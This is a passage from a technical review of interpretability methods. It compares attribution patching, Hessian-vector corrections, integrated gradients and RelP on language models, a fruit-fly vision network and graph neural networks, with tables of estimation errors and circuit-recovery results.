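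When effects along different routes cancel, a small relative error on one route can cause a large relative error in the net effect. Suppose a component raises the output by 10 along one route and lowers it by 9 along another, so its net effect is 1. If the gradient gives the correct value for the first route but $-9.9$ for the second, the 10 per cent error on the second route makes the estimated net effect 0.1, which is 90 per cent too low.

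### Curvature in the rest of the network

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Luyang Zhang and Jialu Wang split the error of attribution patching into two parts. Let $M(a)$ be the output score as a function of one component's activation $a$, and let a patch change $a$ by $\delta$. Then

$$\underbrace{M(a+\delta) - M(a)}_{\text{true effect}} - \underbrace{\nabla M(a)\cdot\delta}_{\text{estimate}} = \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta + \Phi(\delta).$$

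Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$ at $a$. The remainder $\Phi$ is at most $L_3\lVert\delta\rVert^3/6$ in size, where $L_3$ bounds how quickly $H$ changes along the patch, so the first term on the right dominates for small patches.

This formula includes only the component's own curvature. AND and OR have no such curvature, so the gradients matched their single interventions. The mixed derivatives that produce joint effects matter only when two components change at once.

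Zhang and Wang found that a component's own nonlinearity is a poor predictor of the curvature of the whole network, including everything downstream. Across three model families, the whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature, and the two had a correlation of only 0.04. For a neuron with activation function $f$ and input $z$, correcting the estimate by the local term $\tfrac12 f''(z)\delta^2$ gave errors above 750 per cent, worse than no correction. To know how far to trust a neuron's score, a researcher therefore has to look at the layers that use its output.

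A computer can find $\delta^\top H\delta$ without computing the full matrix $H$. It computes the gradient, takes its dot product with $\delta$, and differentiates the result to get the vector $H\delta$. This Hessian-vector correction takes about three times as long as attribution patching. For large patches, Zhang and Wang divide the change into $K$ steps and correct the estimate at each step, which shrinks the bound on the error by a factor of $K^2$.

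### Errors in single patches

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were choosing between two names, completing a fact, and giving a later year than the one in the prompt. For each prompt, they measured the average error for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected, 1 step | Corrected, 5 steps | IG, 10 points | Integrated Hessians |
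|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 10.2 |
| GPT-2, years | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 | 37.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 8.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 44.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run | not run |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | not run | not run |

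Five corrected steps need as many backward passes as IG with ten points. In that comparison, the two methods were statistically tied on seven of nine tasks, and the correction did better on the other two. A single corrected step made the results worse for Pythia-410M, where the patches were so large that the correction overshot.

The good results for IG support averaging the gradient over a patch instead of relying on one endpoint, but they don't support the axioms' way of dividing credit. Zhang and Wang moved one head at a time and kept the others at their original values, so their version of IG estimates the effect of a single ablation and doesn't divide a total among the heads.

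With enough points, this version of IG should match the patching effect exactly, which is why Zhang and Wang treat it as the upper limit on accuracy, so an error of 40 per cent is strange. More points didn't help on Pythia-410M's name task either, where the error was 17.3 per cent with 10 points and 18.5 per cent with 35. Something other than curvature probably causes part of these errors, such as a mismatch between the intervention the researchers measured and the one the gradients describe.

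The comparison with Integrated Hessians, which applies IG twice, is also less informative than it looks. Zhang and Wang attribute the method's larger errors to the weight of $1/4$ it gives $\delta^\top H\delta$, instead of the $1/2$ in the Taylor expansion. But for a quadratic function, the self term supplies the missing $1/4$ because it also averages the first derivative along the path. If only one component moves, completeness makes its self term equal to the whole change in output. The larger errors seem to come from how Zhang and Wang adapted the method to patching.

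Zhang and Wang's argument about computing time is stronger. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so IG with ten points for each head takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt. They estimate that this would take about 25 days per task on one graphics processor, whereas the one-step correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 hours on the larger models.

Part of this saving comes from computing one Hessian-vector product for all heads together and reading off each head's part. Using this shared product changes what the correction measures. For AND with both inputs reset from 1 to 0, attribution patching correctly predicts that each single reset changes the output by $-1$. The shared product includes the mixed derivative, which adds $1/2$, so the corrected estimate is $-1/2$, which is IG's share with the opposite sign. In general, the shared product gives a second-order approximation to IG on the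 straight line, where all components move together. The low errors in several rows suggest that these cross terms between heads are usually small, at least if the tests used the shared product.

Whether a correction is needed also depends on the component. For neurons in two Pythia models, attribution patching had a median error of about 35 per cent when the researchers patched the value before the nonlinearity, and 4 to 6 per cent when they patched the value after it. Arora and colleagues built their circuits from neuron values taken after the nonlinearity, so a single gradient may be accurate enough there, though Llama's neurons have an extra multiplication that Pythia's lack.

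### Right order, wrong size

A correction can improve the estimated effects without changing their ranking much. For GPT-2 on the name task, one corrected step lowered the error on the top five heads by a third, but the rank correlation with the true effects over all 144 heads went from 0.568 to 0.567. The largest gain in rank correlation that Zhang and Wang report is 0.015.

The correction can still change the estimate for an individual head considerably. One head in GPT-2 detects repeated names and has the seventh-largest true effect on the name task, at 0.765. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th, so a circuit of the top 20 heads would have left it out. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. With the correction, the top 20 included all 20 heads with the largest true effects, compared with 19 for attribution patching. The original ranking may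 be good enough for finding a rough circuit, but not for measuring how much a head matters.

Zhang and Wang also worked with Minxing Zheng on a method that replaces second derivatives with a few real interventions. They found that on a single prompt, attribution patching tends to err in the same direction for many components. They patch a small sample of neurons with both large and small estimated effects and compute the median error. They then shift the estimates for all the unpatched neurons by that amount and use their remaining interventions to patch the neurons with the largest estimates.

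On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with using the same computing time only on the largest estimates. Both strategies found nearly all of the ten largest effects, so here too the improvement was mostly in the estimated sizes of the effects, not their ranking. The sample has to be representative, because the error rose in eight of nine settings when the researchers estimated the shift only from the neurons with the largest estimates.

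Errors also tend to recur across prompts, so averaging over a dataset doesn't remove them. For attention heads on factual prompts, a correction learned from earlier prompts lowered the error of the average effects by 75 to 79 per cent. But for one model on the name task, it raised the error by 52 per cent, so the correction isn't reliable enough to use without checking.

### Ablating every connection in a fly model

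Language models have too many edges for researchers to ablate each one in every setting. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) used a smaller network, flyvis, that models how a fruit fly sees motion and takes its wiring from maps of the fly's brain. The network has 604 classes of connection, each linking one type of cell to another. Dhawan ablated every class in ten trained versions of the model and measured the effect on two behaviours: the network's motion output for a moving pattern of stripes, and the reversed motion output when the stripes also switch between dark and light.

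Dhawan compared three replacements for a connection's signal: no signal, its average signal on other films, and its signal when the network is shown the stimulus for the other behaviour. He built a version of each attribution method for each replacement. For IG, he moved all 604 connections together from their replacement values to their actual values. For attribution patching, he multiplied each connection's change by the gradient in the intact network.

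The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare the order of all 604 scores with the order of the measured effects. The last column gives the chance that a method ranks a random connection from the true top 20 above a random one from the rest.

| Method | Score built for | Ablation used | Ordinary motion | Reversed motion | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | zero | zero | 0.777 | 0.614 | 0.936 |
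| IG | zero | average | 0.122 | 0.007 | 0.918 |
| IG | average | average | 0.565 | 0.385 | 0.947 |
| IG | other stimulus | other stimulus | 0.638 | 0.118 | 0.948 |
| Attribution patching | zero | zero | 0.900 | 0.886 | 0.927 |
| Attribution patching | zero | average | 0.190 | 0.062 | 0.933 |
| Attribution patching | average | average | 0.884 | 0.860 | 0.970 |
| Attribution patching | other stimulus | other stimulus | 0.813 | 0.762 | 0.961 |

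Averaged over both behaviours, the correlation for attribution patching with average signals was 0.872 when the score matched the ablation and 0.126 when the score used zero as the replacement. The baseline therefore matters a great deal even if a researcher regards attribution only as a quick estimate of an intervention. Dhawan concludes that the size of a score is meaningful only for the intervention it was built for, but the correlations compare rankings rather than sizes, so they support this only indirectly.

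Finding the most important connections was much easier. Even mismatched scores usually ranked connections in the true top 20 above the others, but the best method placed only about 13 of those 20 in its own top 20.

With matched replacements, attribution patching ranked the effects better than IG in every comparison. This supports judging attributions by interventions rather than by completeness. IG averages the gradient over states in which all the other connections have also changed, whereas a single ablation changes only one connection in the intact network. Attribution patching uses the gradient in the intact network, which is closer to that experiment, as it is for AND and OR. The result could reverse in a network where single changes are large enough to saturate the response.

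### What it means to remove an edge

"Removing an edge" can describe more than one intervention. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) studies this ambiguity in graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules by passing messages along the edges of a graph. Those edges are part of the input, but the same ambiguity can occur with the edges of a circuit.

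Suppose a node averages messages of 6, 3 and 3 from its neighbours, which gives 4. Deleting the edge that carries the 6 leaves an average of 3, because the node now has two neighbours. Setting that message to zero but keeping the edge gives $(0 + 3 + 3)/3 = 2$. The edge's effect is therefore 1 or 2, depending on the intervention.

Di Mauro and colleagues proved that the two interventions agree if adding a message of zero never changes the result and if the weights on the remaining messages don't depend on which edges are present. They built a version of IG for each intervention by applying a scaling factor to every edge either before or after the network computes these weights. They then removed the edges each version ranked highest, up to half of the graph, and measured the change in output.

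For an architecture that meets both conditions, the two interventions gave the same results on all nine datasets, apart from rounding errors. For architectures whose weights depend on the edges, each version of IG found the edges with the larger effect under its own intervention in 9 of 11 tests. Both versions satisfy completeness for their own path, but Di Mauro and colleagues point out that completeness checks only the sum of the scores and doesn't show that any single score or the ranking is correct.

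Transformers raise the same question, because the attention weight on one word depends on the scores of the others. In the earlier example with two high-scoring words, blocking the value that the head receives from one of them cuts the head's output from 0.997 to 0.498. Masking the word so that the head can't attend to it leaves the output at 0.993, because the weight shifts to the other word. Researchers who report the effect of an edge between a word and a head need to specify which intervention they mean.

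### From single effects to circuits

Dhawan also tested whether the highest-ranked connections were enough on their own. He set all the others to zero and required the network to output roughly the right direction and strength of motion on at least six of eight films. This took a median of 320 connections when he ranked them by IG or by their true single effects, but all 604 when he ranked them by attribution patching, the method that best predicted single ablations. Because the true single effects did no better than IG, even exact ablation scores are a poor guide to joint interventions in this network.

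Arora and colleagues compared IG with RelP, a different gradient rule, on a joint test in a language model. RelP treats some parts of the network as constants during the backward pass. For example, the activation function SiLU multiplies its input $x$ by a factor $\sigma(x)$ between 0 and 1. At $x = 1$ its output is 0.731, but $x$ times the ordinary gradient is 0.928. RelP holds $\sigma(x)$ fixed, so the gradient is $\sigma(x)$ and the score equals the output, 0.731. It also fixes the attention weights and the divisors that normalise the residual stream. Where two activations multiply each other inside a neuron, RelP halves the gradient, because otherwise each factor would be credited with the whole product. With a baseline of zero, the scores then satisfy completeness after a single backward pass.

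Methods like RelP violate implementation invariance, because their attributions depend on which parts of the formula a researcher fixes. They can also miss a component that an ablation would find. If $z_1$ is an attention weight, $z_2$ is the value it multiplies, and both go from 0 to 1, IG assigns half of the product to each. RelP assigns all of it to $z_2$, although resetting $z_1$ to 0 would also make the output 0.

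RelP nevertheless found better circuits. When Arora and colleagues used it to rank neurons in their subject-verb agreement test, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly, and ablating them almost completely removed the behaviour. IG needed more neurons and ten backward passes instead of one.

RelP also did better on edges. Arora and colleagues compared attribution methods on the same neurons, whereas the edge ablations for the Local Interaction Basis compared bases. They started with the top 1,000 neurons and removed the edges with the lowest scores. About 100,000 edges chosen by RelP preserved more than 80 per cent of the behaviour when the scores measured only direct effects, excluding routes through other neurons. IG and a version of RelP that included those routes did worse. So at least on this task, a method can find a good circuit without satisfying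 implementation invariance.

The advantage mostly disappears for larger components. The *MIB* benchmark scores circuits of many sizes made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks. One of its measures averages the share of the full model's performance that the circuits recover. The other averages how far this share is from 1, so it also penalises circuits that outperform the full model. The table combines Mueller and colleagues' results on eleven model-task pairs with Arora and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 on five tasks.

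| Method for scoring edges | Performance recovered, eleven pairs (higher is better) | Distance from the full model, Llama 3.1 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 1.56 | 0.10 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 1.30 | 0.16 |
| RelP | not reported | 0.08 |

EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over several points between two prompts, recovers much more performance than the single gradient of EAP. It is better on all eleven pairs when it blends inputs. But recovery values above 1 mean the circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does. EAP-IG therefore seems good at finding edges that promote the right answer. On Llama 3.1, however, the single gradient is at least as good at matching the model.

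Blending inputs does better than blending activations on both measures. This is some evidence for letting the input determine the path instead of using a straight path in the hidden layer. It isn't evidence for conductance, because this version of EAP-IG only resembles conductance.

Zhang and Wang ran the same benchmark with their five-step correction, which scores each edge in isolation. The correction beat EAP and EAP-IG on both measures for five of six model-task pairs. On the sixth, choosing names in Gemma-2-2B, EAP-IG recovered 3.29 and the correction 2.15. Better estimates of single interventions therefore led to better circuits in most of these tests, unlike in the fly model. GIM, by contrast, is designed to find circuits, and its estimates of single effects were worse than those of plain attribution patching for 12 of 13 pairs. The two-word example suggests why, since a method that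 compensates for redistribution has to give each word a score well above the effect of resetting that word alone.

Rankings of attention heads may be too easy a test to tell the methods apart. The method in *Beyond Patching* looks for directions shared by the weight gradients from several paraphrases of a prompt, and uses no baseline or path. Replacing the activations of GPT-2's top-ranked heads with those from a corrupted prompt disrupted the model's behaviour about as quickly with this method's ranking as with the rankings from EAP and EAP-IG. According to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which retuned IG and tested it on an extended version of *MIB*, attribution methods disagree mainly about MLPs. Tests on individual neurons, like those of Arora and colleagues, are therefore more likely to show which method is better.
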